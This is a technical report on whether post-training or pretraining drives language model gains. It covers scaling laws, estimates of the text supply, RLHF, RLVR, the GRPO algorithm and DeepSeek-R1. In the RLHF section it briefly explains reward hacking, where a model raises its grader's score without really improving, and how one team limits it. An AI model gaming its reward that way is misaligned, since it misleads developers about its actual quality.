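# Post-training as the main source of language model capability: the evidence and what it means for alignment

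## How language models are trained, and what the claim says

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. All later training is called post-training. The term began inside OpenAI and became widely known with GPT-4 in 2023, according to *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026).

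Since late 2024, many researchers have argued that public text is running short, that pretraining therefore improves models less than it used to, and that models now improve mainly through post-training. The argument affects predictions of how fast AI will advance and how much that will cost. It also matters for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, because next-token prediction and training by reward may give a model different tendencies.

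### From raw text to a base model

K2-Horizon, a family of open models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, is a convenient example because its makers released data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and uses roughly 23.6 billion of them for each token. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a pretraining run of 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of the family's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that software generated them.

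Pretraining needs no human labels, because the text supplies its own answers. The network sees the text so far and spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The training program then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next would have received a little more. Pretraining loss measures how well this has worked. For a text of T tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

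or in words, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The text has to be "held out", that is, absent from the training data, or the model could score well by memory alone.

Suppose the held-out text reads "The ship left port at dawn", and the model has seen the first three words. It gives "port" a probability of 0.5, then "at" 0.25, then "dawn" 0.125. The negative natural logs are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, and their average, 1.386, is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the three tokens 1.2 times as much probability would have a loss of 1.204 and a perplexity of 3.33. Differences between real models look tiny on this scale, but a fall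 of 0.1 in loss means that the geometric average of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rises by about 10%.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because a token the model gives high probability takes few bits to encode. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as the ability of a raw pretrained model to compress the information in text, and stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. This makes loss useful for the argument about post-training, because it isolates the pretraining stage.

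Loss is less useful for comparing models from different companies. Models split text into tokens differently, so their average losses per token aren't directly comparable. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its own model, avoids this problem by converting loss to bits per byte of text. On a held-out sample of Microsoft's code, six base models ranged from 0.259 bits per byte (Google's Gemma 4 31B) to 0.240 (DeepSeek V4 Pro). The company guides its pretraining with such figures rather than exam questions, partly because a base model can have learned an answer and still get a multiple-choice question wrong because of its format.

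The last stretch of pretraining is called mid-training. For the K2-Horizon flagship, it used another 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully than the earlier ones: long documents, reasoning, code, instruction following, and records of AI agents working through tasks. Mid-training can be counted as pretraining because the objective is still next-token prediction. In *The State Of LLMs 2025* (2025), Raschka recalls classing these techniques as pretraining before the newer term existed. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the purpose of mid-training is to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The book cites OctoThinker, an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning recipe produced strong gains on Qwen models but failed on Llama models, whose mid-training had lacked dense reasoning text. Dividing the credit between pretraining and post-training requires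 deciding how to count such cases.

Developers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, or floating point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per active parameter per training token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the adjustment. For the K2-Horizon flagship, that gives 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining. Microsoft's model, with 34.7 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, comes to about 6 × 10²⁴. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*.

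### From a base model to an assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same method as pretraining but different data. Developers collect pairs of prompts and good responses, and train the model to predict the response. The objective is the same log-probability as before, except that only the response's tokens count (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post-training recipe from Amazon, starts from another developer's base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and trains it on 9.01 million examples. These contain 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion contributed to the loss. The team commissioned no new human writing. It used 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers from earlier language models, so a good deal of SFT now consists of one model imitating others.

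Unlike imitation, which needs a good answer to copy, reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score answers. The model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which one people prefer. That second model then does the grading. Lambert treats OpenAI's InstructGPT of March 2022 as the standard version, with SFT first and RLHF after it. Because the score only approximates what people prefer, a model can learn to raise its score without getting better, which is called reward hacking. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last in their pipeline to shorten the time the model trains on a score it can game. RLHF still improved style a lot, raising the model's win rate on a creative writing test from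 38.6% to 53.0%.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grader is an automatic check, such as comparing a maths answer with the known result or running a program's tests. Raschka explains that this mattered so much in 2025 because SFT and RLHF both depend on expensive responses or preference labels, whereas a checker can mark as many attempts as the developer can generate. RLVR produced the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

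The K2 Team trained its flagship model with RL before SFT, which shows how much the order of stages has loosened since InstructGPT. Starting from the end of mid-training, the team used RL to train five copies of the model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included abstaining when appropriate). In each domain, a verifier scored what the copy did in a sandbox, a search engine, or a conversation with a simulated user. The team then merged the five sets of parameters into one model, looked for remaining weaknesses, and fixed them with SFT on about 330 billion tokens. RL took 4.7 days and SFT took 8.6 days.

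### Four claims in one

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, wrote in October 2025 that the scaling-up of pretraining had "stalled out" and that RL had become the new trend. A year later Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, held that pretraining had never plateaued and had merely become boring. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, goes further. For Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, the many other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. These positions are closer than they sound, because the popular argument bundles together four statements:

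1. Usable pretraining text is running out.
2. Pretraining has therefore stopped yielding much.
3. Recent gains in capability come from post-training.
4. Whoever runs post-training decides how models behave.

None of them entails the next.

Finding out whether text is running out would require comparing the supply of unique, usable tokens with what developers consume, and testing how well repeated or synthetic text substitutes for fresh text. Microsoft AI's figures suggest that the answer varies by kind of text. Its corpus held 29.2 trillion unique tokens. Training went through the mathematics more than five times and the code more than twice, but used only 4.5 trillion of the 8.1 trillion tokens of ordinary web text. That looks like a shortage of mathematics and good code at a company that chose not to use synthetic data. The K2 Team, by contrast, generated about 10 trillion tokens with software.

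The natural evidence for the yield of pretraining is the loss of successive base models on one fixed held-out text. The answer can change with the period. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But a flat stretch in such a series would not by itself confirm the "therefore" in the claim. Developers might have stopped spending more on pretraining because RL offered a better return, or because bigger models cost too much to run. Raschka mentions GPT-4.5, OpenAI's model of February 2025, but its reputation for giving little in return for a larger training budget is a complaint about price. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP as well as against time, which would distinguish a flat stretch where more compute no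 longer helped from one where developers didn't buy more.

The cleanest way to find out where recent gains come from is to compare models that share a base model. Chang and colleagues compared three models built on GLM-4.5-Air-Base that differ only in their post-training: the original developer's release, INTELLECT-3 and Rufus-Air. On IFBench, which tests following exact instructions, they scored 33.6, 29.3 and 76.9, in that order. They scored 24.7, 25.8 and 42.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the model works at a computer's command line, and 73.9, 72.4 and 75.6 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Post-training changed some abilities much more than others, and the biggest changes came where the team had aimed the most training. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, applies a statistical version of this method to 19 open reasoning models, comparing models with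 equal base-model loss released at different dates.

Trends over time are weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its capability index, a single score built from many benchmarks, began rising faster at roughly the time reasoning models arrived. Better pretraining over the same months could also explain the faster rise.

The statement about who decides how models behave could be true even if the other three were false. RLHF was already turning base models into polite assistants in 2022, when pretraining was still acknowledged as the main source of progress. Microsoft AI supports this view, writing that pretraining and mid-training give a model knowledge but "do not specify how the model should behave". Models that share a base but behave differently would be evidence for the statement, and traits that come from the pretraining text and survive whatever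 post-training follows would be evidence against it. The boundary between the stages is also becoming less clear. The K2 Team put instruction-following examples into the pretraining data and agents' task records into mid-training, so whoever assembles those corpora also influences behaviour.

### What "main driver" and "post-training gain" can mean

Some of the disagreement about post-training is only about words. "Main driver" can refer to a share of compute. Lambert shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which pretraining falls from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training rises from 5% to 55%. In the K2-Horizon project, by contrast, pretraining took most of the compute. Pretraining compute can also grow while its share falls. If the two companies' total compute grew more than about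 tenfold over those years, 7% of the later total is more than 67% of the earlier one.

Others use the phrase for a share of the gain on benchmarks. A stage that uses little compute can account for most of that gain, and its share depends heavily on the benchmark, as the three models on one base show. Still others mean whatever puts one laboratory ahead of its rivals. If two laboratories each get 80 points from pretraining, and post-training adds 10 points at one and 20 at the other, post-training explains the whole gap between them but at most a fifth of either score. A researcher who says that post-training is "what matters now" could mean any of these, and could be right in one sense and wrong in the others.

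Part of a "post-training gain" can also come from answer length. Reasoning models write much longer answers than their predecessors, which raises their scores but uses more inference compute, the computation done each time a model answers. Ord tried to separate the effect of length from that of training by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, assuming that the newer model was built from the older one. The older model had already been through post-training, so the comparison covers only what reasoning training added. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the reasoning model gained 34 percentage points. It would have gained about 6 at equal answer length, and the other 28 came from chains of thought up to 30 times as long.

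Both ways of counting are defensible. RL taught the model to make use of a long chain of thought, so one can fairly credit RL with all 34 points. But 28 of those points depend on the model writing a longer answer every time it is used, and only 6 remain without that extra computation. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier compared the same two models by switching the reasoning mode off, and put the split closer to half and half. Even then, the newer model's visible working was about twice as long as the older one's, and Ord counts that extra length as inference. On a set of mock competition problems, Ord attributes 4 points to RL at equal length and 45 to longer answers, so the "gain from post-training" is either 4 points or 49, depending on the method of counting.

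## Scaling on text and the forecast that text would run out (2020 to early 2025)

A shortage of text matters only if more text keeps improving models. Evidence that it does came in 2020, when a group mostly at OpenAI found that pretraining loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and compute.

### Two sets of scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web pages. They fitted a power law to each ingredient, valid when the other is not in short supply. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

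$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

Because the exponents are small, each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%, and each doubling of the text cuts it by about 6%. The two have to grow together. A model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to benefit fully from the extra parameters.

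The group recommended that developers spend most of any increase in compute on a bigger network. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and MT-NLG, from 2022, had 530 billion, but both were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Under the group's recommendation, a thousandfold increase in compute would have required only about six times as much text, so the supply of text would not have been a concern.

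*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned the advice. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and used three methods to estimate how best to split compute between parameters and tokens. All three had parameters and tokens growing in nearly equal proportion, so a thousandfold increase in compute calls for about thirty times as much text. The team traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network. Developers normally shrink it over the course of a run, but Kaplan's group had used one schedule for runs of every length. Short runs stopped before their adjustments had become small, so their loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule matched to their length.

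DeepMind then tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, its existing model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on nearly all the other tasks, though this was only one pair of large runs.

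The team summarised its results in a formula that has become the standard way to reason about data limits:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because earlier text doesn't fully determine what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text.

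The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the published paper made the error worse. For Chinchilla's budget, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind used.

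| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

### What a data limit does to the curve

Suppose a developer starts from Chinchilla's size and has no more text to add. The corrected constants give these predictions:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
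|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| no limit | 1.4 trillion | no limit | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 0.045 and the second by 0.020. All further increases together lower it by another 0.016. The model in the last row uses the same compute as the 7-trillion-parameter model but divides it between parameters and text. Its loss is lower than an infinitely large network could reach on the original 1.4 trillion tokens.

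So under a data limit, each increase in compute would still help, but by less than the one before, and at some point a developer would find a better use for the money. The formula shows this pattern well but is less reliable for exact forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, a 2026 paper, fitted it to DeepMind's smaller runs and found that its predictions got worse the further they went beyond the compute used in those runs.

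### How much text there is

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with one trillion parameters should be trained on 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216.2 trillion. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) examined whether that much text exists. They first forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Their 2024 revision gave a later date and explained the estimate in more detail.

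The estimate started with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, with a plausible range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Combining these figures and their uncertainties gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Including closed platforms and private messages would raise the median to about 3,100 trillion.

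Much of this text is junk. The group judged from filtering experiments that, after removing duplicates, developers could use 10% to 40% of the web's text without hurting the model much. It then raised the total because developers can train on the same text several times, which it took to be equivalent to having at most five times as much text. These adjustments gave an "effective stock" of about 400 trillion tokens.

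On the demand side, training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest known ones in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, they would reach roughly 400 trillion four years later. The group averaged this trend with a projection based on future compute and got a median date of 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. If developers "overtrain", giving a small model much more text than the compute-optimal amount so that it will be cheap to run, the date comes about a year earlier.

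Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers would probably get around the shortage, although people often cite their work as a forecast that progress would stop. They estimated that using private messages and text from closed platforms would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously compromise privacy. They were more hopeful about synthetic text, learning from other kinds of data, and methods that learn more from each token.

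### Reading the same text again

The factor of five for repetition came from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. Most earlier language models had been trained on each document once. This group trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, and varied the number of epochs, or full passes through the data. In one comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

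The group described the falling value of repetition by replacing D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes (R = 3) give 3.7 times the value of one pass, almost as much as four times the fresh text. Sixteen passes give about 10.5 times. The formula's limit is 16 times, but the real limit is lower because the formula leaves out the fact that models that repeat their data too often start to memorise it, and their loss on unseen text rises.

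Other kinds of text can help too. In the group's experiments, adding Python code to an English corpus could help as much as having twice as many tokens, even on tests that involved no programming.

### How opinion turned

In December 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, still thought the data situation was "quite good", according to Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at about 10%. In November 2024, however, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV described disappointing results at three companies. OpenAI's big new model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes, particularly on unfamiliar coding questions, and two sources partly blamed a lack of code to train on. Google's next Gemini was also below expectations. Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Opus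 was better than its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost seemed to warrant.

The same month, Sutskever, who had left to found Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). In December he argued at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end", because compute keeps growing while "we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). He compared data to fossil fuel and spoke of "peak data". As ways forward, he suggested agents, synthetic data, and more computation when a model answers (The Decoder, *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*).

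The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed that the big runs had failed. It wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lee thought both accounts could be true. Lee argued that a dramatically better model would have found buyers at a high price, since OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for its best reasoning model. That is a fair inference about how good the models were, but it is weaker evidence of whether pretraining was still on trend.

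OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Big Technology that the model was proof "that we can continue the scaling paradigm". Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, called it "a nothing burger". Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had originally meant it to be GPT-5. On some tests, GPT-4.5 scored lower than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost about a fiftieth as much to use. Within two months, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5.

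*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by Trevor Chow, checked whether GPT-4.5 was below trend. Meta's eight Llama 3 models, released within eight months of 2024 and ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, give a rough relation between pretraining compute and benchmark scores. Assuming that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute, Chow found that it scored about as well as this relation predicts, or better. On this account, people were disappointed because they compared it with GPT-4o and the reasoning models released since GPT-4. The check is rough because OpenAI has not published the compute of either model, and because GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of improvements in post-training, which the comparison cannot separate from the effect of size.

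### Paused or finished

Chow and some other writers thought that large pretraining runs had paused for reasons that had little to do with text. Part of their argument is that post-training took much less compute to scale up. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, multiplying post-training compute by ten adds only about 9% to the total, while multiplying pretraining compute by ten makes the total almost ten times as large. Post-training could therefore have been the better use of extra compute even if pretraining was still improving models at its old rate. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made this argument in a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. He said that reasoning still had "low-hanging fruit" and that pretraining was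 on hold until reasoning reached log-linear returns, the point at which each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor. He did not deny that pretraining had diminishing returns, which the scaling laws had implied from the start.

The supply of chips was also a constraint. Writing for the publication Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (AI chips) at the start of 2025. Another jump in compute like those between earlier GPT generations would have required a training run of about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have occupied at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments. GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You did not expect a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

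Chow expected the economics to favor larger models again. Reinforcement learning on one kind of task can damage unrelated abilities, so covering many tasks gets expensive, and long chains of thought raise the cost of every answer. At some point, a larger model that needs fewer words to reach the answer becomes cheaper.

Cost and chips explain the pause in pretraining better than a shortage of text does. They account for GPT-5's smaller size. They also implied that pretraining would pick up again as new data centres opened, which would have been difficult if text had been the limit. OpenAI's pretraining loss did start falling faster in 2026. But OpenAI apparently did have a shortage of good code, even if cost and chips explain the pause.

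### Has the data limit arrived?

Developers have not run out of ordinary web text. They began to run short of mathematics and code some time ago, but the shortage is mild and they can work around it.

Sutskever was right that compute was growing faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the compute calls for twice the text, so demand for text must eventually overtake supply.

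At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of C FLOP needs about √(20C/6) tokens. Chow's estimates put GPT-4.5 at about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require about 29 trillion tokens. The largest training set that Villalobos and colleagues list for 2024 is Llama 3's, at 15 trillion tokens. A laboratory planning a run of GPT-4.5's size in 2024 could easily have been short of collected and cleaned text, even though the web held several times more usable text.

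A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 58 trillion tokens. Two passes over a corpus the size of Microsoft AI's, which has 29.2 trillion unique tokens, would be enough, and by Muennighoff's formula the repetition would lose only about 2% of the value of fresh text. Microsoft made a little more than five passes over its mathematics data, which by the same formula still gives about 90% of that value. Overtraining raises these token requirements, sometimes by a lot. Even so, the corpora developers have publicly described in 2026 are well below the 60 to 85 trillion tokens that the old growth trend would have reached by now, though the companies with the strongest models mostly don't describe theirs.

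The value of synthetic text is harder to judge. Villalobos and colleagues found the evidence mixed. Models trained repeatedly on the output of other models can lose the variety of human writing, though mixing in human text reduces the problem. Results were much better in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output before it goes into the corpus. These include the fields where good human text is scarcest. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) gives a more pessimistic assessment, because most open-ended writing can't be checked automatically. The K2 Team's roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens show that a developer can now produce such text on the scale of a whole pretraining corpus, but not how much human text each token replaced.

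Paraphrasing existing documents also has a limit. About Sutskever's fossil fuel comparison, The Decoder pointed out that anyone can copy a file, but copying adds no knowledge. A model may still learn more from a paraphrase than from another pass over the original, but paraphrasing is more like repetition than new text because it draws on the same document.

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test of training with plenty of compute and little text. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. With standard methods, making more passes over the text or adding more parameters eventually made the model worse. Their first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which constantly pulls the parameters towards zero and discourages memorising. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one, and with it larger models kept improving, towards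 a projected minimum loss of 3.43. Their second remedy was to train several models separately and average their predictions. With 300-million-parameter models, this lowered the projected minimum to 3.34, and adjusting the settings for averaging lowered it further to 3.27.

The team estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match all the methods combined. Running many models at once would take a lot of compute, so they trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight of them, and it kept 83% of the benefit. Training a model to imitate another of the same size also lowered the loss, without any new human text. The gain was larger on mathematical text, where averaged models that made repeated passes over 4 billion tokens beat a standard run on 73 billion.

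A fivefold saving at full scale would equal about two years of growth in training sets at the old rate of 2.4-fold a year. Kim and colleagues project that the savings persist with more text, but their main experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the text in Microsoft's corpus.

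## Reinforcement learning on checkable problems (September 2024 to 2025)

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers let developers put more compute into training without collecting more text. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that this worked, and DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published a detailed method four months later.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's first reasoning model was o1. The most influential part of OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) was a pair of charts showing o1's accuracy on AIME, a competition exam for the best American high-school mathematicians, with one attempt per problem. Accuracy rises steadily with the compute OpenAI used for RL in one chart, and with the compute the finished model used for each answer in the other. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor.

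These curves looked like the ones that had led developers to scale up pretraining, and further gains required no extra web text. OpenAI wrote that the limits on scaling this method "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". Ord argues from such charts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that extra RL compute improves performance less than extra inference compute does. But in 2024 developers had spent so little on RL that they could still afford large increases.

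OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model of the time, at one attempt per problem:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 808 | 1,673 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

o1 improved most over GPT-4o on problems that take many steps and have a definite answer. It improved less on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge and on which GPT-4o already did well. On some natural language tasks, human evaluators did not prefer o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o.

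OpenAI ran o1 at its highest inference setting, so the table combines the effects of training and longer answers. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the AIME score further, to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%. Epoch AI points out that o1's improvement over GPT-4o did not take much more training compute.

OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, citing competitive advantage among its reasons, and its announcement did not explain the training algorithm. Outsiders learned how such training could work mainly from DeepSeek.

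### One update, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), seven months before o1. Many later methods are variants of it.

Take a maths problem with a known answer. The model writes eight solutions, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the solutions differ. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight match. The mean score is 0.25, and subtracting it from each score gives that solution's "advantage":

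$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here r is the score and G is the number of solutions, eight in this case. The two correct solutions have an advantage of +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the correct solutions more probable and those of the wrong solutions less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

A simplified model shows the size of the effect. Suppose the solutions differ only in their choice of method, and the model picks the method that works with probability 0.25. If the log-odds of that choice rise slightly, the log-probability of a correct solution rises at a rate of 0.75 and that of a wrong one falls at a rate of 0.25. Multiplying each rate by the solution's advantage and averaging over the group gives

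$$\frac{2(0.75)(0.75) + 6(-0.25)(-0.25)}{8} = 0.1875$$

With a step size of 1, the log-odds rise by 0.1875, and the probability of picking the working method goes from 25% to 28.7%. Real updates are much smaller, and developers make thousands of them.

DeepSeek also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. This step matters little. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared versions with and without it and found similar performance.

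The number of correct solutions matters much more:

| Correct out of eight | Advantage of a correct solution | Advantage of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

The model learns nothing from problems it always fails or always solves. RL therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time, and a supply of problems that gets harder as the model improves. The training signal is also crude, because every token in a correct solution gets the same credit, including tokens in mistaken steps. Only averaging over many solutions separates useful steps from useless ones.

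Two further terms in GRPO keep training stable. DeepSeek generated 8,192 solutions at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the model after each batch, so by the last batch the model differed slightly from the version that wrote the solutions. The first term limits how far one round of updates can push the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. The second is a small penalty that keeps the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

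The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final score from a partial answer. Predicting the score is especially hard with long chains of thought, because the model may later contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group mean. In DeepSeek's own comparison on MATH problems, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so GRPO's main benefit was that it needed less compute and tuning.

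### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1, which was the product, and R1-Zero, which was the cleaner experiment. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no SFT beforehand. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that help in solving a problem, and that imitating them might keep a model from finding better methods. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning and then an answer. The score gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following that format.

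The run took 10,400 updates with 512 solutions each, about 5.3 million solutions in all. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had built from the same base model with conventional post-training, scored 39.2% on AIME.

AIME 2024 took place before the base model's data cutoff of July 2024, so some of its problems could have been in the pretraining text despite DeepSeek's filtering. But memorised answers can't explain the gap on a Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff, where R1-Zero scored 88.1% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2%.

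R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment", a sudden rise in the use of "wait" after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution, which it says caused a jump in both length and accuracy. The sudden rise may therefore be partly due to the new limit, but the limit cannot explain the gradual increase in checking and revising before it was introduced.

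R1-Zero's post-training contained no human reasoning examples, but its pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in that text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

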